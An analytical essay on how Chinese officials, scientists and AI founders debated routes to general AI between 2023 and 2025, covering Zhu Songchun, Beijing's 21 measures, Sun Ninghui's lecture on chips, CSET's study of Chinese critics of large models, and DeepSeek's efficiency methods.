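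In late April, the official summary of a Politburo meeting said that China should attach importance to developing 通用人工智能, build an environment for innovation around it and guard against the risks. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, identifies this as the first time a Politburo summary had promoted the technology. The meeting came less than two months after Zhu's proposal, but the Politburo did not need the proposal to notice the technology, since many delegates at the Two Sessions had already been talking about ChatGPT.

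The Politburo also left the route open. Explaining the statement that Heide quotes, the state-run *Economic Daily* defined the term as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". That is closer to AGI than to office software, and autonomy matters a great deal to Zhu. But the definition doesn't rule out a large model or specify how to build such a system.

Zhu's institute, BIGAI, founded a national key laboratory with Peking University in 2023, with Zhu as director, according to a BIGAI brochure. The Ministry of Education also backed a programme he had started, in which several institutions train AGI specialists together. Both fit what he had asked for, but on a far smaller scale than a bomb programme. The brochure does not link either to his proposal, and the state had been funding BIGAI since 2020, so both may simply have continued that support.

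### Beijing's 21 measures, May 2023

The Beijing city government turned the Politburo's sentence into a set of measures it could budget for. It announced these measures to promote general AI on 30 May 2023, at the close of the Zhongguancun Forum, an annual technology conference, according to China Daily's *Beijing to establish AI innovation hub by 2025* (2023). Beijing matters more than most cities here because it is home to BIGAI, the laboratory that built Wu Dao and many of the companies training large models.

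The English version published by the Beijing Municipal Government (2023) has 21 items. The first three concern computing power and the next three data. Items 7 to 10 are about large models: better algorithms, tools for managing training data, ways of testing the models, and the underlying software and hardware. In item 11, the only one about new paths, the city promised to work on a basic theory of AGI and to explore "general intelligent agents, embodied intelligence, and brain-inspired intelligence". The next six items deal with uses, from hospitals to self-driving cars, and the last four with regulation.

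Of the eleven items on developing the technology, ten supported large models or the compute and data they use. The eleventh covered all other approaches and listed three options, one of which was a general intelligent agent. Such an agent was one of BIGAI's founding aims, so Zhu's ideas had certainly reached the people who drafted the list.

The chip shortage shaped the other ten. In the two city documents Heide analysed, officials described the need for compute as "urgent". They responded with a partnership between Alibaba's cloud business and the Beijing Supercomputing Cloud Center that would pool and subsidise computing power, apparently with priority for the city's large-model teams. If Beijing still ran short, it would draw on machines in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. Item 7 added research on training models more efficiently across many chips. Item 10 added compilers, which translate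 a developer's code into instructions for a particular chip, so that models could run on different AI chips, including Chinese ones.

These are what supporters of the efficiency view would recommend. The city also wanted research on other ways to build general AI, and Heide counts this research among the steps meant to ease the shortages of compute and data. But the English version of item 11 doesn't give that reason, and the fields it names had received public money for years before the export controls. Heide reads the policy overall as a move by Beijing towards the methods of OpenAI and DeepMind, which the controls were hindering. That is almost the opposite of a government using the controls as a reason to change course.

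In a draft of the companion plan for 2023 to 2025, *北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）*, the Beijing Municipal Government said that the city lacked original research and senior specialists, that commercial uses were scattered, and that others controlled some of its key technologies (受制于人). It proposed more original research and more work on the weak links. These remedies can support each other, but they compete for money, and the draft's general principles do not specify how to divide it.

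The measures also use 通用人工智能 (AGI) for different things. The English version includes plans to use "AGI technologies" in government helplines, investment advice and medical triage. In 2023 the term could only mean large models and the products built on them in this context. In item 11, it refers to a scientific goal that needs a new theory. Other local governments used the term mainly for infrastructure. Guangdong's 22 measures for the same field, issued that November, set a goal of having the country's largest stock of AI computing power.

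### March 2024: Zhu and Liu Qingfeng

A year later, Zhu and Liu Qingfeng both told the Two Sessions that AGI was the decisive field of international competition, but they disagreed about almost everything that implied.

Liu, the NPC deputy from iFlytek, put forward a motion for a national AGI development plan. Global Times, which had a copy of a company document, reported in *China ought to formulate AGI development plan* (2024) that he wanted the new plan to make up for shortcomings in the 2017 plan and steadily narrow the gap with the United States in general-purpose base models. His nine proposed measures included five years of special projects on the compute, data and algorithms for Chinese large language models, local government support for the same work, and a self-reliant hardware and software ecosystem around those models. He also wanted China to develop multilingual models with countries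 in its Belt and Road Initiative.

Liu also estimated how long it would take China to catch up. In an interview that Yu translates, he called the continuous comparison of each country's general base models the "main battlefield" of the rivalry. OpenAI's GPT-4 was then the standard, and he estimated that iFlytek's Spark could match it within six months. He described Spark as the first Chinese large language model trained entirely on Chinese computing power. He said the release of GPT-5 might widen the gap to more than a year, but that China could close it within one or two years if it organised compute, data and training well. His position combines the efficiency view with a large hardware programme.

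Liu was also the chairman of iFlytek, which sold large models and stood to gain from all of these measures. The US government had sanctioned iFlytek over surveillance in Xinjiang, so the company had more reason than most to want Chinese chips. None of this makes Liu's advice wrong, and Zhu also had an interest in his own advice, because he had an institute to fund. Yu adds that Liu's proposal included basic research on algorithms and architectures. Liu still wanted the main effort to go into the race that Zhu thought China should stay out of.

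Zhu spoke on 10 March at the "Members' Corridor", where selected CPPCC members meet the press. He said he believed China could find "a technological path that is in line with China's national conditions", as translated by CGTN (2024), the state broadcaster's international channel. This is the closest he came in these reports to telling a national body that China should take its own route. But "national conditions" is a stock phrase in Chinese politics, and Zhu did not say which conditions he meant, nor, again, did he mention chips. He said China could find this path, which suggests he didn't think it had done so yet.

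The scarce resource Zhu did discuss was talent, which he called the key to winning. He described the special AGI classes at Peking and Tsinghua universities and the eight more universities that had joined BIGAI's training programme in 2023. Two years running, he had a national audience and did not use the chip controls to argue for his position, so he may not have considered them his strongest argument.

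Zhu spent the rest of his time on what "general" means. According to Global Times' *China to chart AI exploration path aligned with national reality* (2024), he defined a general system as one that can handle an unlimited number of everyday physical and social tasks, find tasks for itself and act on its own values. His example was Tongtong, a virtual child that BIGAI had just exhibited. He said that she had "the complete neural and value system" of a child of three or four and would one day pour tea and keep people company. This definition fairly describes one kind of intelligence, but it leaves out what large models did best in 2024, such as writing, translating and programming, and requires the abilities in which they were weakest. A committee that adopted it would have ranked Tongtong above GPT-4 before running any test, while one that adopted Liu's benchmarks would have ranked GPT-4 higher.

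Beijing's municipal government was friendly to Zhu's approach and put Tongtong in its 2024 work report, according to the BIGAI brochure. In the national work report that March, Premier Li Qiang instead announced an "AI Plus" initiative to spread AI through the economy, and most delegates took their lead from it.

### What the other delegates wanted

Yu's survey of the 2024 meetings suggests that both men were unusual. Most delegates treated AGI as a distant goal with little bearing on the economy, and only a handful mentioned research on it. Some had supported an all-out national effort in 2023, but in 2024 delegates wanted AI in factories. When they discussed obstacles, they named compute, data and skilled people. Relatively few brought up basic research on algorithms and architectures, where a different route to AGI would have to start.

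In 2023, Zhou Hongyi had wanted a Chinese version of the Microsoft and OpenAI partnership. He now said that China needed more time to catch up in base models and could meanwhile develop "with Chinese characteristics" through specialised applications. The phrase sounds much like Zhu's path suited to national conditions, but Zhou meant large models trained on company data for particular industries.

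Those who stressed the chip shortage proposed ways to develop Chinese chips. Deng Zhonghan, a CPPCC member and academician, said that the AI contest depended on compute, which depended mainly on chips, according to China Electronics News. He recommended that China set its own technical standards and build an industry around them, as Intel and Microsoft had done with the personal computer. Cao Peng of the online retailer JD.com thought the most important step was to start using Chinese processors, because their makers could improve them quickly only if they had many customers.

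Zhang Yunquan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, made the case most fully. He complained that scores of Chinese companies were training similar models, often on top of foreign open-source ones, and so dividing the country's compute among too many projects. He wanted the state to combine resources for a few "sovereign-level" large models and for supercomputers and AI chips, with teams organised as they had been for "Two Bombs, One Satellite". He warned that a country that fell behind in such models risked sanctions and suppression. Zhang used the same historical comparison as Zhu, but to argue for large models, and he tied it to American pressure and hardware, which are both absent from the published parts of Zhu's proposal.

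### Wu Zhaohui's "multiple paths"

On 24 March, two weeks after Zhu's remarks, Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, told the China Development Forum that China should explore AGI by multiple paths (多路径探索通用人工智能的发展). The government uses this yearly conference to present its economic policy to foreign companies and scholars. Among public statements by national officials in this period, Wu's came closest to endorsing a search for alternatives.

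According to the official summary by Liu Changjie, Wu said that ChatGPT and OpenAI's video generator Sora had opened the way to AGI, and that large models had become "the mainstream technical route" (大模型已经成为主流技术路线). He expected other techniques to merge with large models and bring AGI sooner, in a new phase where large and small models would work together. The line about multiple paths, which could pass for support of Zhu if read alone, came later, in a sentence about producing original research at the frontier.

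Wu therefore held the portfolio view, with large models as the main route. He had taken a similar position the summer before, in the speech presented in CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*. There he recommended links between brains and computers as one direction for the field, while predicting that ChatGPT would start a new industrial revolution. In the summary of the 2024 speech, he gave scientific reasons for variety and mentioned neither chips nor American controls. He was speaking to foreign executives, an unlikely audience for a long discussion of those subjects, so the omission is weak evidence of what the ministry discussed in private. Wu also gave no budget, and "multiple paths" could describe almost any division of money. The Five-Year Plan adopted in 2026 is better evidence of what the central government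 wanted.

### Sun Ninghui's lecture of April 2024

Sun Ninghui gave the fullest advice of the period on 26 April 2024, when he lectured to members of the NPC Standing Committee on AI and "intelligent computing" after their session had finished. Sun is an academician of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and, like Zhang, works on computer architecture at the Institute of Computing Technology. Such lectures for legislators are relatively rare, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs, which also reports that the NPC put the text on its website on 30 April. Backer (2024) reposted the complete Chinese text with a rough English translation in *Shaping Algorithmic Governance in an Era of "High Quality Development"*.

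Sun began by saying that all progress in AI since 1956 had rested on new computing devices and greater computing power. The expert systems of the late twentieth century, which reasoned with rules written by people, failed because the time and memory they needed exploded as problems grew more complex and because nobody could list all of common sense. Neural networks did better because, given enough data, they could learn much of that common sense.

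Both of Sun's objections apply to some degree to Zhu's programs, which also rely on built-in knowledge and search through possible interpretations. Unlike Sun, Zhu did not expect common sense to come from masses of data.

Sun then explained large models as systems that "win by being big". He loosely described the scaling law as a "log-linear" relation of performance to parameters, data and compute, and concluded that developers could keep improving models by enlarging them. He also told the legislators that some abilities rise quickly once a model passes a certain size, and that scientists disagreed about why. His four research frontiers were models that combine text with images and sound, video generation, embodied AI, and AI for scientific discovery. Large models were central to them. His robots, for example, would be controlled by a large model, although he hoped that a robot could also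 combine neural networks, symbolic knowledge and the study of behaviour.

Sun was cautious about AGI itself, which he called extremely challenging and controversial. He cited a neuroscientist who lost a 25-year bet with a philosopher that science would explain by 2023 how the brain produces consciousness. He compared the study of intelligence to physics, where physicists understood the large-scale world thoroughly before they turned to atoms. He said that researchers working on large models were still studying intelligence on the large scale and did not yet understand it well enough, and that it would be hard to look for answers directly in the nervous system. His argument casts doubt on large models, and more doubt on brain-inspired AI, but he made no recommendation about either.

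#### The four difficulties

Sun listed four obstacles for China and said that American policy was behind many of its problems.

1. The United States had long led in core AI abilities, and China was following. China was behind in top specialists, basic algorithms, base models, training data and training compute, and would remain so for a long time.
2. China could not buy the best AI chips, and restrictions had long held back its own chip manufacturing. Sun named Nvidia's A100, H100 and B200 among the banned products, and Huawei, Loongson, Cambricon, Sugon and Hygon among the companies on the Entity List. Both the manufacturing processes China could use at scale and the performance of its main AI chips were two to three generations behind.
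3. The Chinese software ecosystem was weak. Nearly 20,000 people worked on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, which Sun put at 20 times the staff of all Chinese AI chip companies together. Nvidia spent $5 billion a year on it, dozens of times as much as its Chinese counterparts.
4. AI was still expensive and hard to use outside the internet and defence industries, because each new industry needed a great deal of custom work.

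The second difficulty is the chip ban, and the third makes it worse. Developers write their models with tools that run best on Nvidia's chips. They would have to adapt and retest their programs to switch to a Chinese chip, so even one as fast as Nvidia's would be hard to sell, and with few buyers its maker could not afford to improve the software. Sun says Chinese companies added to the problem by building separate, incompatible chips, systems and programming tools. Allowing China to buy the H100 again would have eased the second difficulty but probably made the third worse.

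If each generation doubled a chip's performance, the two-to-three-generation gap would mean that a company needed four to eight Chinese chips to match one leading foreign chip, plus the electricity and connections to run them together. It could still train a large model, but training would cost more.

#### The three choices

Sun next set out three decisions for China. The first was about technical systems, by which he meant the sets of standards and patents that tie materials, chips, machines and software together. He described three possible systems, which he called A, B and C.

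| System | What China would do | Drawback, according to Sun |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stay compatible with the American-led system, especially CUDA, as most Chinese internet companies do | The gap is hard to narrow and sometimes widens |
| B | Build closed systems for fields such as the military, weather forecasting and justice, on chips that Chinese factories can already make | It cannot unite Chinese industry or spread abroad |
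| C | Build an open-source system with partners around the world | None given |

He called A more realistic but plainly preferred C. He wanted Chinese companies to become leading contributors to an open system based on RISC-V, a set of basic processor instructions that began at the University of California, Berkeley, and that anyone can design a chip around without paying for a licence. Companies would share one set of software built on international standards, along with high-quality data and open-source general large models. Sun called A, B and C three roads, and said that different Chinese companies were already on the first two. That gives little support to Backer's reading of them as successive stages, in which China first catches up with the United States, then closes off critical sectors and finally exports an open system.

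Sun's second decision was that China should compete mainly on infrastructure rather than on having the best model. He argued that most small Chinese companies need cheap AI that is easy to use, so China should be the first to supply data, compute and algorithms as public utilities, "like water and electricity". A national network would link computing centres, and the infrastructure would include general-purpose large models on which companies could build specialised ones.

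The third decision was whether to apply AI mainly to the "virtual" economy of finance and online services or to the "real" economy of physical production. Sun recommended the real economy. He said American manufacturing had fallen from 28% of national output in 1950 to 11% in 2021, whereas China had the world's most complete range of industries and plenty of private industrial data. He suggested starting with industrial equipment, where China was strong, and medicines, where it could catch up quickly. The hard technical part would be combining AI algorithms with the physical laws that govern machines and materials. He also listed deep learning and large models, along with virtual reality and the metaverse, among the things Silicon Valley had hyped since 2007. This was the lecture's most dismissive remark about deep learning and large models, and it concerned how Americans used them.

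#### A different system for the same models

Sun accepted the assumptions about compute behind the argument for a different route, that the United States controls the chips and that a follower has trouble catching up. But he concluded that China should change the chips and software under large models, and he did not ask the legislators to give up such models or bet on another theory of intelligence. The Diplomat's *Chinese Leadership’s In-House Lecture Offers Valuable Insights into China’s AI Strategy* (2024) accurately sums up the lecture as a strategy for the real economy and for overcoming American restrictions, which does not include reaching AGI by other means. In 2018, Tan Tieniu had told the same committee that researchers were already preparing for what would follow deep learning. Sun instead took the largest deep learning models as the foundation and worried about who controlled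 the machines they ran on.

Sun's institute had a stake in this advice. Loongson, Cambricon and Sugon all grew out of the institute, which also works on RISC-V processors. Sun therefore knew the second and third difficulties first-hand and had a reason to think the future lay in chips, much as Zhu's career gave him reasons to think it lay elsewhere.

RISC-V would also solve less than the lecture implied. An open instruction set lets Chinese designers work without a foreign company's permission, and shared software could eventually make developers less dependent on Nvidia. Neither gives China a factory that can make the most advanced chips, and Sun himself had said the country was two to three generations behind in manufacturing. His "vast ocean" of cheap chips would suit millions of small companies that want to run models that are already trained. Training the largest models takes many fast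 chips working closely together, and for that China would still need better factories, foreign chips or methods that used far less compute.

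## How widely Chinese scientists shared the view by the end of 2024

Most of the people who advised China's national bodies in 2023 and 2024 wanted the country to build large models. An American study, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), gave a different impression of what Chinese scientists thought. It examined the faults Chinese researchers found in large language models (LLMs) as a route to AGI, and how China was dealing with those faults. CSET's web page for the study describes "a chorus of ranking Chinese scientists" who thought it unwise to rely on large models alone. The study quotes ten scientists, so Zhu Songchun was clearly not alone in his doubts, but it is less clear how widely they were shared or whether they amounted to a case for a different route.

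Hannas and colleagues conclude that China invests heavily in LLMs but also backs other routes to AGI, especially brain-inspired ones. They think American companies, which have concentrated on LLMs, would have little to fall back on if LLMs stalled. They recommend that Washington replace this "monoculture" with public support for several approaches and monitor Chinese research more closely through publicly available sources.

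They also suggest that China could repeat its success with solar panels, where government decisions early in the century gave it at least 75% of world production. The comparison has the same weakness as Zhu's with the atomic bomb, because solar panels already worked when China began investing in them. The authors give no figures for what either country spends on the alternatives, so they can show that China funds several routes but not that it spreads its money more widely than the United States does.

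### The 24 papers

The research papers came from two searches. The first, of a CSET database in Chinese and English, found 35 papers published since 2021, mainly by Chinese authors, that mentioned both AGI and LLMs. The second, a web search mostly of Chinese institutes' own sites, found another 43. The lead analyst rejected 15 of the 78 as off topic. A specialist reviewed the remaining 63 and highlighted 24 as examples of work on the problems that keep LLMs from becoming general.

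Like the 850 papers in CSET's 2023 study, these 24 cannot show how common a view was. A team that believed in scaling and trained a bigger model might never have mentioned AGI in its paper. The same search of papers by American authors would turn up plenty of work on false answers and weak reasoning, since researchers everywhere study these problems. Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that the Chinese criticisms resemble those made abroad.

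BIGAI, the institute Zhu directs, also appears on ten of the 24 papers, and Zhu is a named author of six. At least eleven papers were written or co-written by at least one of the ten quoted scientists. In the authors' view, this overlap makes the public statements more authentic, and it does suggest that the scientists meant what they said. But it also means that the papers and the statements are not independent measures of opinion.

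Some of the papers pursue other principles. Three draw on the brain, including one co-written by Xu Bo of the Institute of Automation on helping networks learn new skills without losing old ones, with little computation. Another paper presents Taichi, a chip that computes with light and performs 160 trillion operations per second for each watt of power. Others look for weaknesses in LLMs. In one, Zhu and his co-authors argue that LLMs reason from the meaning of words and not from the abstract form of a problem.

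At least five of the papers, however, are about making large models work better. One teaches LLMs specialised subjects through reading-comprehension exercises. Another reviews ways to adapt a trained model by adjusting only a small part of it. Two more deal with learning from few examples and with recognising what happens in videos. The fifth, from 2021, is about controlling what a language model writes, and Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin were among its co-authors. Tang had founded Zhipu, one of China's leading LLM companies, and Yang later founded another, Moonshot AI. The title of a sixth paper, by Cheng Bing, describes ChatGPT and similar systems as opening a new paradigm for economics, which does not suggest doubt about them.

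Even papers on the weaknesses of LLMs may come from engineers who expect LLMs to lead to AGI, since those engineers have a strong reason to work on the weaknesses.

### What the ten scientists wanted

The public statements, which date from October 2022 to July 2024, are better evidence because the scientists give their views on the route to AGI in most of them.

| Scientist | Post | View of large models | Mentions computing cost |
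|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu Songchun | Director of BIGAI | Making them bigger cannot produce AGI | No |
| Zeng Yi | Head of a brain-inspired AI laboratory, Institute of Automation | Only systems that mirror the brain and its evolution will do | No |
| Shen Xiangyang (Harry Shum) | Head of the academic committee, Peking University's Institute for AI | The current route will not bring real intelligence | No |
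| Li Wu | Neuroscientist, Beijing Normal University | Adding parameters alone will not bring true intelligence | No |
| Tang Jie | Tsinghua professor, founder of Zhipu | Scaling has far to go, but AGI also needs embodiment and ideas from the brain | No |
| Zhang Yaqin | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research | Combine them with physical laws and structured knowledge | Yes |
| Huang Tiejun | Founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Combine them with embodied and brain-inspired AI | No |
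| Xu Bo and Mu-ming Poo | Directors of institutes for automation and for brain science, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Give them bodies and learning rules closer to biology | Yes |
| Zheng Qinghua | President of Tongji University | They use too much data and compute, forget, reason poorly and miss their own errors | Yes |

Zhu is the most explicit advocate of the replacement view. In the press in 2023 and 2024, he said that nobody could reach AGI by continuing to enlarge existing models, a claim missing from the published parts of his 2023 proposal to the CPPCC. He likened China's achievements in LLMs to climbing Everest when the goal was the Moon. His reasons were that such models lacked a cognitive architecture, could not reason about causes or mathematics, and had no values of their own to direct what they learned.

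Zeng's position is just as firm, but his statement appeared on 10 October 2022, seven weeks before ChatGPT, so he can't have been judging the models that started the debate. It also appeared three days after the United States announced its chip controls, but in the passage that Hannas and colleagues quote, Zeng talks about the brain and evolution, not chips. Shen's remark is as strong as Zhu's, though he credits the idea to the American critic Gary Marcus.

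Five of the ten (Tang, Zhang, Huang, Xu and Poo) wanted to supplement large models. Huang named three paths to AGI: models trained with large amounts of data and compute, embodied models that learn by trial and error, and emulation of the brain. He expected scaling laws to keep working but thought AGI would have to combine all three paths, because a model trained on stored data doesn't learn from a changing environment as an animal does. Tang said in March 2024 that scaling "still has a long way to go", although it did not guarantee AGI. He thought studying the brain might inspire better systems, though they would not have to work like the brain.

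Zhang appears in the study as a critic of large models who complained of low efficiency, a poor grasp of the physical world and "boundary issues". But in his own summary of his views, *人工智能发展的一些观点* (2024), dated 6 June, he wrote that large models would be the main technical and industrial route for the next ten years and would lead to AGI within 15 to 20 years. He wanted to improve large models and thought this would require new foundations. He expected that new designs might displace the Transformer within five years, and asked for algorithms a hundred times as efficient.

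The same document casts doubt on one detail of CSET's account. Hannas and colleagues take "boundary issues" to mean the difficulty of dividing Chinese text into tokens, since written Chinese has no spaces between words. But in his June summary, Zhang named tokens as one of the two core elements of large models, along with the scaling law, because developers can turn every kind of data into them. Zheng's criticisms also came with more praise than the study conveys. The headline of the article it cites calls large models the pinnacle of current AI before mentioning their four flaws.

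The paper treats official statements similarly. It quotes Wu Zhaohui on multiple paths to AGI but leaves out his statement that large models are the mainstream route. It also cites a three-year plan for embodied AI that Beijing's Haidian District issued in April 2024. More than 90 companies in the district were developing large models at the time, so the plan is better evidence that the district was pursuing several approaches than that it was changing direction.

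Hannas and colleagues do not say how many scientists' statements they read or how many of those favoured scaling. They carefully word what they report as doubts that LLMs could reach AGI "by themselves", and many of the people who build LLMs could agree with that. This claim is also much weaker than the argument for a different route, because a robot or brain-inspired system that contains a large model still needs the chips to train that model.

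### Computing cost without chip controls

The ten scientists made nine sets of statements, since Xu and Poo wrote theirs together. Three of the nine mention the cost of computing, and none mentions export controls. Hannas and colleagues don't mention the controls in the study either. They quoted short passages, chosen for what they say about LLMs, so some of these scientists may well have discussed the controls elsewhere. Zhu spoke about the American lead in chips in a January 2025 interview. But the study does not support the idea that the controls caused the scientists' doubts about LLMs.

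Not every remark about the computing that AI requires was a claim that China could manage with far fewer chips. Xu and Poo, for instance, suggested improving or replacing backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how much each parameter contributed to an error. Backpropagation accounts for about four of the six operations in Kaplan and colleagues' estimate of training compute, so even a replacement that required no computing would cut the total only to a third, unless it also learned from less data. That large reduction would benefit any laboratory, including American ones.

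Hannas and colleagues offer political control as a practical reason for Beijing to support alternatives. LLMs are hard to censor because nobody can see clearly how they arrive at an answer. Zhu proposed a system with built-in values, which Hannas and colleagues think would appeal to leaders who fear that large models could undermine the Party. This is plausible, but they present it as their own inference, and Beijing had found another way to manage the risk: rules issued in 2023 require developers to file their models with the authorities.

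Miao, Wang and colleagues (2024) mentioned those rules in *From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence*, a Chinese survey that compared China and the United States in compute, data, algorithms and industry and found China behind in all four. Several of them were colleagues of Xu and Zeng at the Institute of Automation. The survey called the shortage of compute China's first challenge and listed the speed of Nvidia's H100 as 1,979 trillion operations a second, against 280 trillion for Huawei's Ascend 910. Nvidia's figure assumes a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic and doubles the result, so the H100 was about three and a half times as fast, not seven.

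Miao and colleagues regarded generative AI as an important way to reach AGI, and they saw the chip shortage as a reason to improve its hardware rather than to leave large models. They wanted processors designed for generative AI, more investment in chip manufacturing, and computing centres near the cheap renewable power of western China, just as Bitcoin miners had gathered where electricity was cheap. To address the shortage of data, they proposed a system that would let organisations train models together without handing over their records.

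### The founders who chose to scale

The leaders of China's top AI start-ups had also thought about AGI, and they chose large models. DeepSeek is the best example, because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, cared more about research than about selling products. When he set the company up in May 2023, its stated aim was human-level AI (Yu Lili, 2023, *The Madness of High-Flyer*). Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for the work and had 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips.

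In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business publication Waves (暗涌), translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He said DeepSeek had to study new model structures to get more capability from limited resources, and he described this as research needed for scaling up. He did not conclude that the company should look for a route to AGI without large models.

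One such structure was multi-head latent attention. To write each new token, a language model keeps information about all the earlier ones in memory. DeepSeek compressed this information, which cut the memory needed to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount. This and a design that uses only part of the network for each token helped bring the price of running DeepSeek V2 down to one yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

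Liang also thought China's best methods were behind. He estimated that Chinese developers needed about twice the compute because of weaker model structures and training, and double that because their models learned less from the same data. This fourfold gap raises the loss by about 7% under the 2020 scaling formula. Better research could close it, and DeepSeek was trying to do that. But research alone could not supply the missing chips, which is presumably why Liang named the chip shortage as his main problem.

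Like Zhu, who had complained about borrowed code in 2017, Liang wanted China to stop copying, but he thought it could be original within large models. He said the real gap with the United States was between originality and imitation, and that Chinese AI could not remain a follower forever. He also thought Chinese companies lacked confidence more than capital. When the interviewer mentioned growing doubts about the scaling law, Liang said he was relatively optimistic. He thought AGI might take two, five or ten years.

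Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI calls computing power a necessary condition for AGI in *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, ChinaTalk's translation of an interview from 21 February 2024. He said researchers had worked on AI for 70 or 80 years and scaling was "the only thing that actually works". He also said any new architecture had to be both scalable and general. BERT, Google's 2018 language model, was not general enough because it could never write an article, however large it became.

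Advocates of other routes can reply that the historical record is not a fair test, because their systems never had comparable budgets. But it is reasonable to hold those systems to Yang's standard, and a system that learns one task from very few examples has not yet met it.

Yang's plans depended on the chips that the United States was restricting. He hoped to train a model with 10^26 operations within a year. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so the run would require about 32,000 of them for three months. Yang acknowledged the need for more compute, but said only that resources would eventually go where they made sense. He also wanted to use chips more efficiently, and described competition between laboratories as a search for ways to get more from the same scaling law.

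Moonshot AI founder Yang Zhilin continued to support scaling. When he presented a model for mathematical reasoning in late 2024, he said that scaling still worked but that developers were now scaling different things, according to KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid, but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder*. In March 2026 he called scaling the foundation of all past progress in AI and described it as a contest of efficiency rather than brute force, as Li (2026) reports in *2026中关村论坛|杨植麟:以底层创新重塑全球AI技术标准,输出智能时代中国方案*.

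Zhipu is harder to place, because its founder, Tang Jie, is one of the ten scientists in the CSET study and studied what large models could not do while building bigger ones. In slides from 2023, his research group, Tsinghua KEG, argued for scale on the grounds that models with around 100 billion parameters had shown complicated reasoning that smaller ones lacked. In his 2024 slides, *GLM*, Tang conceded that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had revealed a generation gap between American and Chinese work on large models. By then his teams had produced a model with 10 billion parameters in 2021, one with 130 billion in August 2022, and GLM-4 in January 2024.

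Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said in Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* that the main obstacle shifts over time between algorithms, data and compute. He recalled that in the early days many people thought better algorithms could lead straight to AGI.

### Other readings of Chinese opinion

Neither the founders nor CSET's scientists are a random sample. People who start companies to train large models generally believe in them, and their investors expect them to say so. Comparing the number of founders with the number of professors therefore cannot show what most Chinese AI researchers thought. That would take a survey of a defined group, such as researchers who published at a major conference, with separate questions about whether large models are enough for AGI, whether they are necessary, and whether China should put less money into them. Tang would probably have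 answered yes to the second question and no to the other two.

The computer scientist Li Guojie, however, wrote in *智能计算技术的历史性突破与巨大挑战* that many scholars and entrepreneurs firmly believed in general algorithms backed by powerful computing, expected the scaling law to hold for years, and were still investing in bigger models.

Even the founders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence differed in emphasis. Huang Tiejun thought that AGI would need brain-inspired and embodied AI as well as large models. Zhang Hongjiang, the academy's founding chairman, told a conference in December 2024 that scaling had not slowed significantly. TMTPost's *Multimodal Large Models on the Horizon, and the AGI Singularity Is Approaching* (2024) quotes him calling large models that handle several kinds of data "the ultimate models for AGI". He expected these models to run robots too, so he saw embodiment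 as something they would make possible.

Liang's view of the chip shortage hardly changed. In July 2026 he told investors that China's biggest gap with the United States in AI was in resources, according to meeting minutes described in Zhang Yushuo's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Drawing on the leaked minutes, ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* concluded that he still saw machine learning as the way to general intelligence, and limited hardware as a constraint DeepSeek had to work within.

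## 2025: how DeepSeek changed the argument

Zhu Songchun had spoken at two of the CPPCC's annual meetings without mentioning chips in any published remark. He did discuss them in the interview, published by a state-run financial news site on 12 January 2025, in which he objected to a "U.S.-dominated narrative" of insurmountable barriers. *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025) reports that he urged China to stop rushing about in response to foreign narratives and to follow the maxim 你打你的、我打我的. CSET translates this as "you do you, and I'll do me", but it is a military saying of Mao Zedong's that literally means "you fight your way, I fight mine". Eight days after the interview was published, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that had got past some of those barriers by staying on the American route.

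### Confidence and technology in Zhu's interview

Much of the interview is about economics. Zhu argued that the narrative steers investment towards American companies. If it does, belief in their dominance could help make them dominant, whether or not large models lead to AGI.

Investors' reaction to R1 gave him some support. A week after its release, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, wiping out $589 billion in market value, a record for an American company, as Li Guojie (2025) notes in *DeepSeek引发的AI发展路径思考*. Part of Nvidia's share price had evidently rested on the belief that building leading AI required ever more of its chips. It is harder to show that the same belief held back investment in China. According to figures Li cites, American AI investment in 2023 was 8.7 times China's, and Chinese private investment in AI fell by 44% that year. But he also puts all Chinese investment in technology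 start-ups at 8% of the American level, which suggests a general shortage of risk capital.

Zhu's technical claim was that China should build agents driven by their own values, using "small data, big tasks". He did not measure how much compute such an agent would need. He also argued, more modestly, that people were wrong to equate general AI with big data, big compute and large models, to treat compute as the only thing that mattered, and to neglect better algorithms, better data and practical uses. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek could have agreed with nearly all of the second argument while continuing to build large models.

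The two claims partly conflict. Zhu listed China's huge population among its advantages because it supplies massive data for training models, but such data helps the approach he wanted China to leave. He also complained that in the "Battle of the Hundred Models" of 2023, investors had put too much money into companies that copied one another. On his account, Chinese investors lacked confidence in original ideas, not in large models, and DeepSeek's success could easily encourage them to fund more large models.

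### How DeepSeek saved compute

DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3, a language model it had released in December 2024. V3 used the same basic method as earlier large language models. It is a Transformer that learned to predict tokens from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek's savings came from how it organised the calculation.

An ordinary large model uses all its parameters on every token, but V3 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), 58 of the model's 61 layers each contain 257 small networks called experts. One of them works on every token. The model scores each of the other 256 on how well it suits the token, runs the eight with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

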